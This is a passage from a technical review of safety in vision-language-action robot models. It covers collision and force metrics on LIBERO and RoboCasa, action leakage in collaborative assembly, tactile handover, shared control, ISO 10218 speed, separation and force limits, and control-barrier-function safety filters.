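On LIBERO, the fifteen models with average success above 90% had a violation in 18 to 28% of their rollouts. On RoboCasa-365, 38 to 56% of each model's successful rollouts included a violation. No rollout broke the torque limit, but contact forces reached 200 N in 12% of LIBERO rollouts and 40% of RoboCasa-365 rollouts. Much of the force in a collision comes from stopping the moving arm, so a motor can stay within its torque limit during a hard impact. The torque check is also too loose for the wrist joints, because it applies the same 87 Nm limit to them as to the other joints, while their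 real limit is 12 Nm.

A yes-or-no check treats 201 N and 500 N alike, so Fan and colleagues also score how deep a violation goes. For force *F* in newtons, the score is

*d* = min(1, (*F* − 200) / 200)

for any *F* above 200. A contact of 201 N scores 0.005, one of 300 N scores 0.5, and anything from 400 N upwards scores 1.

The violation rate depends heavily on the thresholds. Raising the force limit from 200 N to 500 N lowers the share of successful runs with a violation from 20% to 11% on LIBERO and from 46% to 26% on RoboCasa-365. The simulator's force peaks are not fully reliable, and many last a single control step. Ignoring these single-step peaks removes 64% of the force violations on LIBERO and 30% on RoboCasa-365. Some tasks may be impossible to complete without a violation under the current rules. When the robot had to move an object from a drawer to the counter, every successful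 run by every model included one.

The percentages are therefore a poor estimate of how often a robot would do damage. Comparing models on the same tasks is more useful, because moderate changes to the thresholds mostly left the rankings similar.

### Two models with 99% success

On LIBERO's Spatial suite, π0.5 and a smaller model called VLA-Adapter had exactly the same success rate. Fan and colleagues' percentages correspond to these counts:

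| | VLA-Adapter | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 200 | 200 |
| Successes | 198 | 198 |
| Successes without a violation | 183 | 151 |
| Successes with a violation | 15 | 47 |
| Failures with a violation | 2 | 2 |
| Rollouts that displaced another object | 15 | 47 |

π0.5 and VLA-Adapter rank equally on success, but π0.5 had a violation in 24% of its successes and VLA-Adapter in 8%. Nearly all of the difference comes from nudging other objects by 5 millimetres or more. Nudging a box of biscuits that far hardly matters, but nudging a full glass at the edge of the table does. The size of the gap is uncertain, because π0.5 had only 29 successes with a violation in another set of 200 rollouts on the same suite.

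Fan and colleagues used that second set to test a remedy. They collected 607 pairs of successful π0.5 rollouts from the same starting scenes, one with a violation and one without, and trained the model to prefer the one without. Successes with a violation fell from 14.5% of rollouts to 8.2%, averaged over three training runs, while overall success fell from 99.5% to 98.7%. Success labels alone could not have taught the model this preference, because both rollouts in each pair succeeded.

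### Tasks with hazards built in

*ForesightSafety-VLA* (Lyu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) added hazards to simulated tasks instead of checking existing ones. Its 66 scenarios include hot pans, fragile objects and narrow gaps. A violation occurs when the robot uses too much force, enters a heated zone, leaves too little clearance, brings two arms too close together, or performs steps in the wrong order. For each hazard, the program calculates a margin, such as the permitted force minus the measured force. A negative margin is a violation and a small positive one is a warning. In one rollout, the arm lifted a pot successfully but spent 62% of the time in a warning or violation zone.

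OpenVLA-OFT, the best of the four models with full results, completed 48% of rollouts, and one in eight of those successes included a violation. ACT, a small imitation-learning model from 2023, completed 32%, and three in eight of its successes included a violation. ACT's failures were also more dangerous, since 54% of them included a violation, compared with 29% for OpenVLA-OFT. Fan and colleagues point out that the benchmark's thresholds are unpublished, which makes its rates hard to compare with theirs.

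A weak model is probably more dangerous than a good one, but among good models the success rate is a poor guide to safety. On RoboCasa-365, Fan and colleagues compared five models with success rates from 43% to 82%, and between 45% and 48% of each model's successes included a violation. Within a single set of tasks, they found only a weak link between success and safety. Lyu and colleagues conclude that more capable models are generally safer, but their four models differ more in kind than Fan and colleagues' five, and their scenes require skill to avoid the hazards.

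### Jerky motion and quality of execution

A rollout can also get worse without breaking any limit. Jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, is a common measure of this, and high jerk puts more stress on the arm. A program can estimate it from four successive gripper positions:

(*x*₄ − 3*x*₃ + 3*x*₂ − *x*₁) / Δ*t*³

With positions 0.1 seconds apart, steady movement through 0, 1, 2 and 3 centimetres has zero jerk. If the last position is 4 centimetres instead, the jerk is 10 metres per second cubed.

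Higham, Izzo and colleagues (2026), in *Is Success All You Need?*, measured how successful rollouts change under seven disturbances, including a different camera angle, sensor noise and reworded instructions. When the camera angle changed on the Spatial suite, π0.5 succeeded in 69.7% of rollouts and another VLA, VLANeXt, in 68.0%. But π0.5's successful rollouts took 22.5% longer than its undisturbed ones and had 24.1% more jerk, while VLANeXt's took 4.2% longer and had 3.2% more jerk. π0.5's gripper also opened and closed 37.8% more, which suggests repeated grasps. In one successful rollout, it dropped the bowl and picked it up again.

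Each percentage is relative to the model's own normal behaviour, so the figures don't show which of the two models moves more smoothly. Leaving out failures can also hide the harm a disturbance does, because if it turns clumsy successes into failures, the remaining successes look cleaner. Higham and colleagues suggest this as one reason changed lighting sometimes made successful rollouts more alike.

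Valle and colleagues checked such measures against human judgement by having engineers grade 908 successful simulated rollouts as high, medium or low quality. π0 and another VLA, SpatialVLA, were fairly similar in how often they picked up an object when told to, succeeding 161 and 191 times in 500 scenes. But the engineers rated only 51 of π0's successes as high quality, compared with 132 of SpatialVLA's.

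The most consistent measure of quality was how abruptly the gripper's velocity changed. In the picking task, its rank correlation with poor grades was between 0.56 and 0.70 for all three models tested (1 would be perfect agreement). When OpenVLA had to move one object near another, the correlation was only 0.07. Valle and colleagues also tried to measure a model's uncertainty by running it four times on the same input and comparing the commands. This tracked the grades reliably in only one of twelve combinations of model and task, and in half of the combinations the four commands were identical.

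Smoothness measures miss some errors. The engineers gave low grades to some rollouts that left the object turned the wrong way, which could spill an open bottle, but this error was not visible in the arm's motion. An average over a whole rollout may also miss a hard contact, since the typical force violation on LIBERO lasted one control step, or 50 milliseconds.

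## Collaborative assembly with sixteen participants

A robot's movement can be smooth and within every limit but still come at the wrong time. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Learning to Assist*, using a robot arm that helps a seated person put things together. The instruction stays the same for the whole task, so the model has to infer from the camera images whether the person needs a bolt, a screwdriver or more time.

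### Three tasks and two models

In the simplest task, the person and the robot each put four blocks into a fixture. The person places a block, and the robot adds one of the same colour, or one of either colour if the person's block was purple. In the chair task, the person bolts a seat and a back onto a base, in either order. The robot has to see which part the person has started on, hand over the right screwdriver and bolts, and take the screwdrivers back at the end. The radio task takes about five and a half minutes and involves two tool handovers (one in each direction), eight part handovers and two steps the robot does itself.

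For the demonstrations, one person sat at the table while a second controlled the arm remotely. The team fine-tuned π0.5 on 100 demonstrations of a task and trained a diffusion transformer, which had no earlier robot training, on the same data. Both models produce 16 commands at a time, or 1.6 seconds of motion, and in this comparison the arm carried out the first eight. The team tested each model in ten rollouts on the blocks and ten on the chair, with a person who was not in the training data. The results table gives averages per rollout.

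| | Blocks, π0.5 | Blocks, diffusion transformer | Chair, π0.5 | Chair, diffusion transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress | 100% | 95% | 100% | 50% |
| Total time | 71 s | 120 s | 121 s | 318 s |
| Mistakes the robot recovered from | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 6.2 |
| Failures that needed a reset | 0.0 | 2.1 | 0.0 | 0.9 |

The diffusion transformer scored 50% on the chair because it succeeded when the person assembled the parts in one order and failed in the other, although the demonstrations were balanced between the two. Xu and colleagues attribute π0.5's better result to its earlier training on other robot tasks. That is plausible, but the two models also differ in design, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of that training.

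The earlier training seems to help more with handling objects than with interacting with people. The team trained π0.5 on 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 demonstrations of the radio task. It made no errors in handling objects even with 20, but handovers took up to 60 demonstrations to become reliable.

Running the arm at 1.5 times the demonstrated speed cut the block task from 71 to 63 seconds but saved no time on the chair, because the robot can often fetch the next bolt while the person is still tightening the last one.

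### How a handover leaks into the waiting time

*Premature assistance* is a helping movement that starts before the person is ready, such as holding out a screwdriver while the person's hands are still busy. Xu and colleagues trace it to the way action chunks divide a demonstration, and call the cause *action leakage*.

Suppose that in one demonstration the person works until 9.7 seconds and then holds out a hand. The operator takes a moment to react, and the arm starts to move at 10.0 seconds. Training pairs every image with the 16 commands that followed it, at ten commands a second:

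| Image taken at | The person is | Commands that wait | Commands that hand over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.4 s | working | 16 | 0 |
| 8.8 s | working | 12 | 4 |
| 9.2 s | working | 8 | 8 |
| 9.6 s | working | 4 | 12 |
| 10.0 s | holding out a hand | 0 | 16 |

The 12 images from 8.5 to 9.6 seconds all show a person working, but the chunk of commands paired with each image already includes the start of the handover. These images look much like the many earlier ones in which the person was working and the arm stayed still. The model therefore learns that when a person is working, the arm should usually wait, but occasionally should wait for only a few commands and then start moving.

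At run time, the arm waits beside a busy person while the model samples one chunk after another, and eventually one includes a movement. Whether the arm executes that movement depends on the execution horizon. In this example, a horizon of 4 is safe because the operator's reaction time means that the first four commands after every image of a busy person keep the arm still. With horizons of 8, 12 and 16, the executed part includes a movement for 4, 8 and 12 images respectively. If the operator had anticipated the hand and moved early, even a horizon of 4 would have included some of the movement.

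Even a small chance of starting early in each chunk adds up while a robot waits. At 1.5 times normal speed and a horizon of 12, the arm uses about 375 chunks in five minutes. If one chunk in 100 set off early, the arm would make almost four false starts in that time. A false start can also continue into a whole handover, because once the arm has left its usual waiting place, the new images no longer resemble waiting. Xu and colleagues call this a false commitment.

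Action chunks help with the opposite problem, in which the robot pauses and never starts again. This can happen when a policy outputs one command at a time, because every image of the paused arm looks like the one before. With chunks, the policy can learn to pause for a set number of steps and then move. This is useful when the robot works alone, but beside a person, the right moment to move depends on what the person does next.

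Jang and colleagues blamed unwanted starts on training data with no examples of holding still. The assembly demonstrations contain plenty of waiting, yet the arm still starts moving too early. More waiting data makes early starts rarer but does not eliminate them. The gate Jang and colleagues tested would not help either, because it checks whether the instruction changes the planned movement, and here the instruction is the same before and after the person is ready.

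### Steering the arm back to its waiting place

Xu and colleagues' remedy leaves the trained model as it is and intervenes when it generates a movement:

1. Before the robot is used, a clustering program finds waiting points, the places where the gripper waited in the demonstrations. Each point has a radius based on the spread of its cluster.
2. While the robot runs, the model generates 16 candidate chunks at once. A program gives each one a score *r* between 0 and 1. The score is high if the gripper is near a waiting point now, would still be near it at the end of the chunk, and would not drift away from it. After each flow-matching step, the program redraws the 16 candidates and favours those with better scores. At the end, it picks the one with the highest score.
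3. The program then pulls every position in that chunk towards the waiting point.

The redrawing in step 2 approximates the distribution

π′(*A* | *o*, *ℓ*) ∝ π(*A* | *o*, *ℓ*) · e^(λ*r*)

with λ = 2, so a chunk with a perfect score counts e² ≈ 7.4 times as much as one with a score of zero. Picking the best candidate at the end probably matters more. If 80% of all chunks set off early and the 16 candidates were independent, the chance that every one of them set off would be only 3%.

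The pull in step 3 replaces each planned gripper position *x* with

*x*′ = (1 − *w*) *x* + *w* *B*, where *w* = *r*₀ · *m*^0.05

Here *B* is the waiting point, *r*₀ scores how close the gripper is to it now, and *m* is the best score any candidate received for where it ends and how far it drifts. The small exponent makes the pull act almost like a switch. With *r*₀ = 1 and *m* = 0.01, *w* is still 0.79, so a target 5 centimetres from the waiting point moves to about 1 centimetre from it. The arm leaves the waiting point only when practically no candidate would keep it there, which should happen once the person holds out a hand.

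Outside the radius all scores are zero and the model behaves as usual. A robot that has already drifted out therefore gets no help.

### Five minutes beside an idle person

To test the remedy, the team left the robot holding an object, such as a screwdriver, beside a person who sat still for five minutes with both hands on the table. Each figure is the average number of false commitments in eight trials:

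| Execution horizon | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 2.8 |
| Choosing among candidates only | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Pull only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| Both | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

Only a horizon of 16 caused frequent false commitments. At a horizon of 12, there were few for steering to prevent, but it reduced the gripper's wandering over five minutes from 2.20 metres to 0.24.

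A smaller test on the radio task, with the same horizon of 12, gave a very different result. The robot averaged 7 false commitments in five minutes without steering and none with it. Each condition had only two trials, and the rate evidently depends heavily on the particular handover, so neither 0.2 nor 7 is a reliable general figure. The team also noticed more false starts when the person moved, which people do constantly in real assembly work.

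Steering makes the robot slower to respond when the person is ready. Over 50 handovers, mean reaction time rose from 0.285 to 0.403 seconds. Generating 16 candidates instead of one accounts for about 0.02 seconds of this. The rest may come from the choice among candidates. If each candidate has a 95% chance of starting the arm moving once the hand is out, there is only a 44% chance that all 16 do, so the arm will often wait for another round.

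The team tested for the same problem in a simulation without a person. They trained π0.5 to wait for a light before grasping a block, then never switched the light on. The arm still reached for the block, which supports the view that the action chunks cause the problem, rather than anything specific to people.

### What the participants experienced

Sixteen people aged 19 to 55, most with little experience of robots, each assembled the radio twice. The robot used a horizon of 4 without steering in one condition and a horizon of 12 with steering in the other. Half the participants started with each condition. Everyone had practised beforehand with an experimenter controlling the arm.

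All 16 participants completed the radio in both conditions, and the robot made no false commitments in either. With the longer horizon and steering, the assembly took significantly less time and the robot needed fewer resets, but the robot also made significantly more mistakes that it then corrected, such as missed grasps. With the shorter horizon, the robot took longer to commit to a movement. Eleven participants preferred the longer horizon and described it as smoother and faster, while the five who preferred the shorter one found it more accurate.

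The robot also bumped people's hands more often with the longer horizon, eight times (0.5 per participant) compared with once (0.06) with the shorter one. Xu and colleagues attribute this to slower reactions rather than steering, because seven of the eight collisions happened away from any waiting point. The timing supports this explanation. At 15 commands a second, the robot goes 0.8 seconds without new images with a horizon of 12, and 0.27 seconds with a horizon of 4. At 250 millimetres a second, the gripper travels 200 millimetres in the longer interval and 67 in the shorter one. Most of the collisions were light touches, and nobody was hurt. The collisions tended to happen when a participant held a hand higher than the people in the demonstrations had, near the edge of the camera's view.

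The team ran many comparisons without correcting for their number, so these results are less certain than "significantly" suggests. The p-value for the collisions is about 0.04, which would not be significant after correcting for even two comparisons. If participants had no preference, a split at least as uneven as 11 to 5 would occur about one time in five. The questionnaires on workload, usability and teamwork showed no significant differences.

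The study also changed the horizon and the steering together, so comparing its two set-ups does not show the effect of steering alone. The team left out a horizon of 12 without steering because it had produced false commitments in early runs. Both set-ups scored below average for usability, possibly because the robot needed about one reset per assembly.

### Knowing when to let go

The arm in these trials could detect an outstretched hand by camera, but cameras give much less information at the end of a handover, when the robot has to decide whether the person has taken hold. *Temporal Tactile Encoding and Compliance for Intent-Aware Robot-to-Human Bimanual Handover* (Marra, Berti and colleagues, 2026) describes a humanoid robot that uses fingertip force sensors to make this decision. A fine-tuned version of GR00T N1.5 controlled the robot, which held a box in both hands.

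The model receives a summary of the last 0.9 seconds of touch, because a bump and the start of a pull can't be told apart from a single reading. In recordings with taps, shakes and pushes in the wrong direction, a version that used only the current reading planned four long false openings, while the version with the touch history planned none. Separate software makes the hands give way when someone pulls on the box, a behavior the team calls compliance.

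Ten people who had not taken part in the demonstrations did ten trials with each of three versions. In half the trials the robot was supposed to let go of the box, and in the other half it was supposed to hold on for 30 seconds while the person touched, tapped or briefly tugged it.

| | Touch and compliance | Without touch | Without compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct outcome | 93% | 54% | 82% |
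| Median delay before release | 1.70 s | 2.35 s | 2.00 s |
| Peak pull before release | 4.1 N | 4.7 N | 4.7 N |
| Participants who ranked it first | 9 | 1 | 0 |

The version without touch hardly distinguished the two situations, since a robot that always let go would have scored 50%. When the person took hold of the box but did not pull, this version kept its grip in only one trial out of ten. The version without compliance distinguished them better but didn't yield when pulled, and people sometimes pulled the box out of the robot's hands before it opened them. The full system failed four of the ten trials with short, sharp tugs, which were the hardest type for it.

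Marra and colleagues' recording method should also prevent action leakage. The participant announced the real pull, and the operator let go about one second later. The robot carries out only 0.8 seconds of each chunk, so any demonstrated release within the part it would execute follows an image taken after the pull began. Marra and colleagues' own reason for the pause was to let the person take the weight and the sensors register it. An operator in an assembly task could pause the same way, though the robot would presumably learn to be slower too. Here, people pulled for a median of 1.7 seconds before the robot let go.

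### Signals from an unfamiliar person

In both of these studies, the robot worked with people it had not been trained on. The earlier *Robotic Assistant* (An, Yang and Katzschmann, 2025) adapted OpenVLA-OFT so that a robot would pick up whichever of two cubes a person pointed at and hand it over. It worked with the person in the training data, but with someone else it completed only one trial in ten. In the other nine, the robot did not recognise which cube the person meant and fell back on a fixed routine, as if nobody had pointed.

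The team calls this trainer overfitting. Pointing may be harder to learn than the cues in the assembly tasks, because a half-built chair looks much the same whoever builds it, while hands and gestures vary from person to person. Marra and colleagues used eight people in their demonstrations, which probably helped. The pointing system took about 0.3 seconds to respond, which its users found barely acceptable.

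People can avoid some of this guesswork by speaking. In *Replanning Human–Robot Collaborative Tasks with Vision–Language Models via Semantic and Physical Dual–Correction* (Kato, Kiyokawa and colleagues, 2026), a robot holds a metal frame while a person attaches a bracket, and responds to requests such as to hold it a little more to the left. A general vision-language model chooses among roughly 15 grasps that planning software has already found to be reachable without a collision, so "more to the left" selects a different grasp. The same words barely changed the path of the VLAs that Park and colleagues corrected in simulation.

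On the real robot, this worked in 66.7% of trials for holding the frame and in 75% for exchanging a tool after a correction. A second model compared images from before and after each action. In simulation, it sometimes lowered the success rate because it reported failures that had not happened.

Two recent trials of joint carrying also used methods other than a VLA. In *Safe and Interpretable Multimodal Path Planning for Multi-Agent Cooperation* (2026), a person and a wheeled robot carried a plastic pipe between obstacles. They reached the goal in 70% of trials when a vision-language model worked with a path planner and in 20% with the planner alone. *Learning Human-Humanoid Coordination for Collaborative Object Carrying* (2025) reports tests with 23 participants and a humanoid trained by reinforcement learning. Xu and colleagues did not test joint carrying.

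### Sharing control with a joystick

Another way to get the timing right is to have the person control the robot at critical moments. *Assistron* (Song, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for people with motor impairments that runs π0.5 without fine-tuning. The user speaks an instruction and the model moves the arm. A small network monitors the wrist camera's images for signs that the gripper is about to grasp or release something. When it detects them and π0.5 also plans to open or close the gripper, the user takes over with a joystick. The user can also step in at any other time.

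During these moments π0.5 still helps, because the program treats the joystick command *u* as evidence about the movement the user wants. At each flow-matching step it adds a correction to the velocity *v*:

*v*′ = *v* + [(1 − τ) / τ] · (*u* − *Â*) / (*c* + σ²)

*Â* is the model's current estimate of the finished movement, *c* is a term that shrinks from 1 to 0 along the path, and σ² represents how imprecise the joystick is. A smaller σ² gives the user more control. Averaging the joystick command with the model's output works less well when the two point in different directions. In a drawer test, averaging produced longer gripper paths than the correction did.

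Seventeen able-bodied novices used the arm to open a drawer and put four objects in their places, with a limit of seven minutes:

| | π0.5 with voice only | Assistron | Joystick only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-tasks completed | 13.7% | 91.3% | 96.3% |
| Average time | over 420 s | 324.5 s | 305.9 s |

The 13.7% is far below the 100% that π0.5 reached on the blocks and the chair, where it had 100 demonstrations of each task. Assistron was no faster or more successful than the joystick, but it was less work. With Assistron, users steered for about 135 seconds and spoke for 48. Together that is about 40% less than the 306 seconds of the joystick condition, assuming users steered throughout the latter. They reported less mental and physical effort with Assistron, and also less trust.

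Song, Fu and colleagues found that people who were slow with the joystick saved the most time. Some of this correlation would be expected even if skill made no difference, because a participant who happens to have a bad joystick run will look slow and then appear to improve. Shared control cannot make up for every error by the model. After one user opened the drawer and asked for the grape, π0.5 stayed at the drawer until the user moved the arm away. Tests with people who have motor impairments are still to come.

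### Tolerating people and making way for them

A person at the same table can also distract the model. In *Bridging Embodiment Gaps*, Su, Meo and colleagues (2025) ran OpenVLA-OFT and π0 on a soft 5-kilogram robot arm that bends when pushed, and also ran OpenVLA-OFT on a conventional arm. They had people move freely in view of the cameras. They report that this did not affect performance as long as nobody covered or interrupted the workspace, but give no success rates for these runs.

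The result shows that a VLA can work with people in its camera images, but not that the robot makes way for them, since a model that ignored people completely would pass the same test. In another trial, the soft arm was feeding someone a marshmallow when a person pushed it away for about five seconds. It then returned to its path and finished the task. Su and colleagues count this as robustness, but someone who pushes a robot away from their face may want it to stop. The safety in this case comes from the arm's light, flexible body, not from the model.

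To make way, a robot has to change its movement in response to a nearby person. In the factory cell described in *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026), separate software slows the arm when someone comes close and stops it when someone enters its workspace.

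## ISO 10218: speed, distance and force limits beside people

ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, includes the rules for slowing an arm, stopping it or limiting its force when someone is within reach. Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 covers its integration into a workplace. ISO published new editions of both in February 2025, replacing those of 2011.

*Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková et al., 2026) compares the two editions. The 2011 edition named four ways for people and robots to work together but did not explain how to implement them. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification from 2016, supplied the missing guidance by setting limits on speed, distance, force and pressure. Most of that specification is now in Part 2. The formula for the separation distance has become binding. The force and pressure limits for 29 regions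 of the body are still in an informative annex, but the main text refers to them and requires integrators to measure contact forces and pressures.

The 2025 edition also drops the term "collaborative robot", since only an application can be collaborative. An application includes the workpiece, the task program and any supporting machines. An arm that is safe when it hands over a foam block may not be safe when it hands over a screwdriver. This is a problem for VLAs, because a user can change the task with one sentence. If an integrator has assessed only the handover of bolts, the model may still act on an instruction to hand over a knife.

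According to Hartmann and colleagues, the standard excludes domestic settings, so it does not cover household robots like those π0.5 was built for. *ISO 10218-2:2025* (2025), a page on Part 2 from the Estonian standards body EVS, also lists places open to the public and dangerous loads such as molten metal as exclusions.

### How reliable a protective stop has to be

Safety functions are the parts of a control system that protect people. The protective stop, for example, halts dangerous movement when a sensor detects someone. *The new standards for industrial robots*, an IBF Solutions article by a member of the standards committee, gives the stop's default reliability as performance level d. Under ISO 13849-1, that means an average of less than one dangerous failure per million hours. A designer can choose a different level after a more thorough risk assessment.

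VLA benchmarks measure reliability much more coarsely. π0.5 scores 97% on LIBERO, which means it fails about three times in 100 attempts. Showing by testing alone, with 95% confidence, that a model has less than one dangerous failure per million hours would require running it for about three million hours without one.

The 250 millimetres a second in earlier examples is the maximum for a different safety function, reduced speed. This function mainly protects technicians who set up or teach a robot at close range, though contact at that speed can still hurt.

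IBF Solutions lists three types of collaboration. In hand-guided control, a person steers the arm directly. Speed and separation monitoring keeps a moving arm from reaching anyone. Power and force limiting allows contact but limits its force.

### The protective separation distance

With speed and separation monitoring, the arm must be able to stop before it and an approaching person meet. For constant speeds, the formula from ISO/TS 15066 is

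*S* = *v*ₕ (*T*ᵣ + *T*ₛ) + *v*ᵣ *T*ᵣ + *B* + *C* + *Z*

- *v*ₕ is the person's speed towards the robot, *T*ᵣ the reaction time before the arm starts to brake, and *T*ₛ the time it then takes to stop. The first term is the distance the person covers in all that time.
- *v*ᵣ is the robot's speed towards the person, so *v*ᵣ *T*ᵣ is how far the arm travels before it brakes.
- *B* is the braking distance.
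- *C* allows for how far a hand can reach into the sensor's field before the sensor detects it.
- *Z* allows for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

Suppose a person walks at 1.6 metres a second towards an arm that moves at 0.5 metres a second. The arm takes 0.1 seconds to react and another 0.3 seconds to stop, travelling 0.1 metres as it stops. The allowances *C* and *Z* add up to 0.2 metres.

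Now suppose that the stop has to come from the VLA, which takes in new images only when it computes a new chunk. With the longer horizon in Xu and colleagues' assembly trials, that could take 0.8 seconds. The distances in metres are:

| | Reaction in 0.1 s | Reaction in 0.8 s |
|---|---|---|
| Person's movement | 0.64 | 1.76 |
| Robot's movement before braking | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| Braking distance | 0.10 | 0.10 |
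| Allowances | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Separation distance | 0.99 | 2.46 |

The person and the arm approach each other at a combined 2.1 metres per second, so each extra second of reaction time adds 2.1 metres to the required separation. If the required separation were 2.46 metres, the arm would have to stop for anyone who walked past the bench.

A faster model would shorten the distance, but it could still receive an image of the person and keep the arm moving. The protective stop therefore must not depend on the model. A safety-rated sensor has to detect the person, and a separate controller has to brake the arm whatever the current chunk contains. After the stop, the program should discard the rest of the chunk, since the model computed those commands for a scene that has changed.

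Solving the formula for the robot's speed gives the fastest the arm may move at a given distance *d*. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, use this version:

*v*ₘₐₓ = √(*v*ₕ² + (*aT*ᵣ)² + 2*a*(*d* − *D*)) − *aT*ᵣ − *v*ₕ

Here *a* is the arm's braking deceleration and *D* is the smallest distance it has to keep from the person. Their values are 1.6 metres per second for the person's speed, 0.15 seconds for the reaction time, 2.5 metres per second squared for *a* and 0.25 metres for *D*. With these, the arm may approach at 1.02 metres per second from 1.5 metres away and at 0.56 metres per second from 1 metre away, and it has to stand still at 0.49 metres. A robot that hands bolts to a seated person is usually closer than that, so it has to use the other method.

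### Power and force limiting

*Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026) derives the speed limit for contact from a simple model. The robot is a moving mass *m*ᵣ, the body part is a mass *m*ₕ that can move away, and the tissue between them is a spring of stiffness *k*.

1. The robot hits the body part at speed *v*. The spring compresses until both masses move at the same speed, which is *v* · *m*ᵣ / (*m*ᵣ + *m*ₕ) because momentum stays the same.
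2. By then the masses have lost kinetic energy of ½ *v*² · *m*ᵣ*m*ₕ / (*m*ᵣ + *m*ₕ), and the spring has stored it.
3. A spring that presses with force *F* stores an energy of *F*² / 2*k*.
4. Equating the two energies at the highest permitted force gives the highest permitted speed:

*v*ₘₐₓ = (*F*ₘₐₓ / √*k*) · √(1/*m*ᵣ + 1/*m*ₕ)

The force limits come largely from a University of Mainz study, which measured how much slow, sustained pressure it took to cause pain in 100 healthy adults. ISO/TS 15066 allows at least twice as much force for a brief impact after which the body part can move away.

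For the forearm, the limits are 160 newtons of sustained force and 320 newtons in a brief impact. The specification gives the forearm an effective mass of 2 kilograms, which includes part of the upper arm and shoulder, and a stiffness of 40 newtons per millimetre. It takes the robot's effective mass as half its moving parts plus the load. An arm with 16 kilograms of moving parts and a 2-kilogram load therefore counts as 10 kilograms, and

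*v*ₘₐₓ = (320 / √40,000) · √(1/10 + 1/2) = 1.24 metres a second

A forearm trapped between the robot arm and the table cannot move away, so Zanella and colleagues recommend treating its mass as infinite. This lowers the speed limit to 0.25 metres a second at 160 newtons. They point out that ISO/TS 15066 changes only the force limit for trapped body parts, not the mass, and so would permit 0.62 metres a second.

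The derivation also leaves out the force from the motors. A controller like π0.5's pushes harder the further the robot arm is from its target, so the force on a person's trapped forearm can keep rising after the impact. The robot therefore needs a limit on motor force as well as on speed.

The estimate of the robot's effective mass is rough too, because the true value varies with the arm's pose and the direction of impact. Zanella and colleagues cite experiments in which the estimate was often too cautious but missed hazards in some poses. Tools matter even more, because where pressure is the stricter limit, the permitted speed is proportional to the contact area. A screwdriver tip with a tenth of the area allows only a tenth of the speed.

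Integrators check these limits by measuring contact forces at critical points, which they choose from experience. This suits a robot that repeats a fixed path. A VLA generates a new path in every rollout, so an integrator would have to assume contact with any part of the body within reach, including the face, which has a much lower force limit than the forearm.

### Changing a command as little as possible

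A protective stop keeps people safe but interrupts the work. A safety filter can instead alter a dangerous command and let the robot continue.

Many filters use a control barrier function, *h*. It is positive while the robot is in a safe state and zero at the boundary. In the simplest case, *h* is the distance between the gripper and a zone it must not enter. The filter accepts only commands for which

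d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α*h*

With α = 10 per second, a gripper 10 centimetres from the zone may approach at up to 1 metre per second. At 1 centimetre the limit is 0.1 metres per second, and at the boundary it is zero. If the robot starts in a safe state and the condition always holds, *h* never becomes negative.

Many commands may satisfy the condition. The filter picks the one closest to the VLA's command *u*ᵥₗₐ by solving a small optimisation problem at every control step:

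minimise ‖*u* − *u*ᵥₗₐ‖² subject to d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α*h*

Suppose the gripper is 1 centimetre from the zone, and the model commands 0.3 metres a second towards it and 0.2 metres a second sideways. The filter reduces the speed towards the zone to 0.1 metres a second and leaves the sideways speed unchanged, so the gripper moves past the zone.

If the model directs the gripper straight at the zone, however, the command has no sideways movement to keep. The gripper slows down and stays at the boundary, because the closest safe command doesn't lead around the obstacle. *Route-Guided CBF-QP Repair for Safe Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) addresses this by adding a term to the optimisation that favours safe commands along a route past the obstacle and back to the task.

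Parma and colleagues used the same mathematics for speed and separation monitoring, with a conventional controller instead of a VLA. Their *h* is the smallest distance between robot and person predicted during an emergency stop, minus 0.25 metres. The prediction uses the person's measured acceleration, while the conventional rule assumes the person keeps approaching at 1.6 metres a second. In 15,000 seconds of simulated pick-and-place, a robot under the conventional rule completed 41 laps of its path, averaging 15% of normal speed. With a basic barrier filter, it completed 994 laps but strayed far from the path. A second version of the filter limited how far the arm could stray, which cut the average deviation by 63% in simulation and by about half on a real UR10e arm.

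### Published results with VLAs

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, were among the first to combine a barrier filter with a VLA. In their system, AEGIS, a vision-language model identifies the object most likely to be in the way, a detector finds it in the images, and depth cameras measure its shape. AEGIS encloses the object and the gripper in ellipsoids and keeps the ellipsoids apart. The optimisation takes about a third of a millisecond.

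Hu and colleagues tested AEGIS with π0.5 in 1,600 simulated rollouts on LIBERO tasks with added obstacles. The share of rollouts without a collision rose from 17.1% to 68.9%. Task success rose from 57.8% to 67.5%, partly because the arm no longer knocked obstacles into its own path. But on the long tasks, success fell from 54.3% to 46.3%. Hu and colleagues explain that avoiding an obstacle can move the arm to positions that are rare in the model's training data, such as unusually high ones, and the model may not recover from them.

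*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) extends this filter to the wrist and forearm and makes the keep-out zone follow a moving object. The table compares both filters on π0.5. Its figures are percentages of rollouts, averaged over six kinds of hazard, five of them moving. A "collision" is any displacement of the hazard by more than 1 millimetre.

| | No filter | AEGIS | Agarwal's filter |
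|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | 65.6 | 35.7 | 27.3 |
| Recorded contact with the robot | 53.9 | 23.6 | 13.2 |
| Task success | 62.9 | 62.6 | 61.4 |
| Success without a collision | 29.4 | 44.9 | 50.4 |

In 16 trials with a real SO-101 arm, the filtered robot touched the hazard three times and completed the task 11 times. Without the filter, it touched the hazard in 11 of 16 trials and completed the task in 13. The filter takes about 2 milliseconds and checks every command against the arm's measured position, so it doesn't have to wait for the model, which takes 177 milliseconds per chunk on the same laptop processor.

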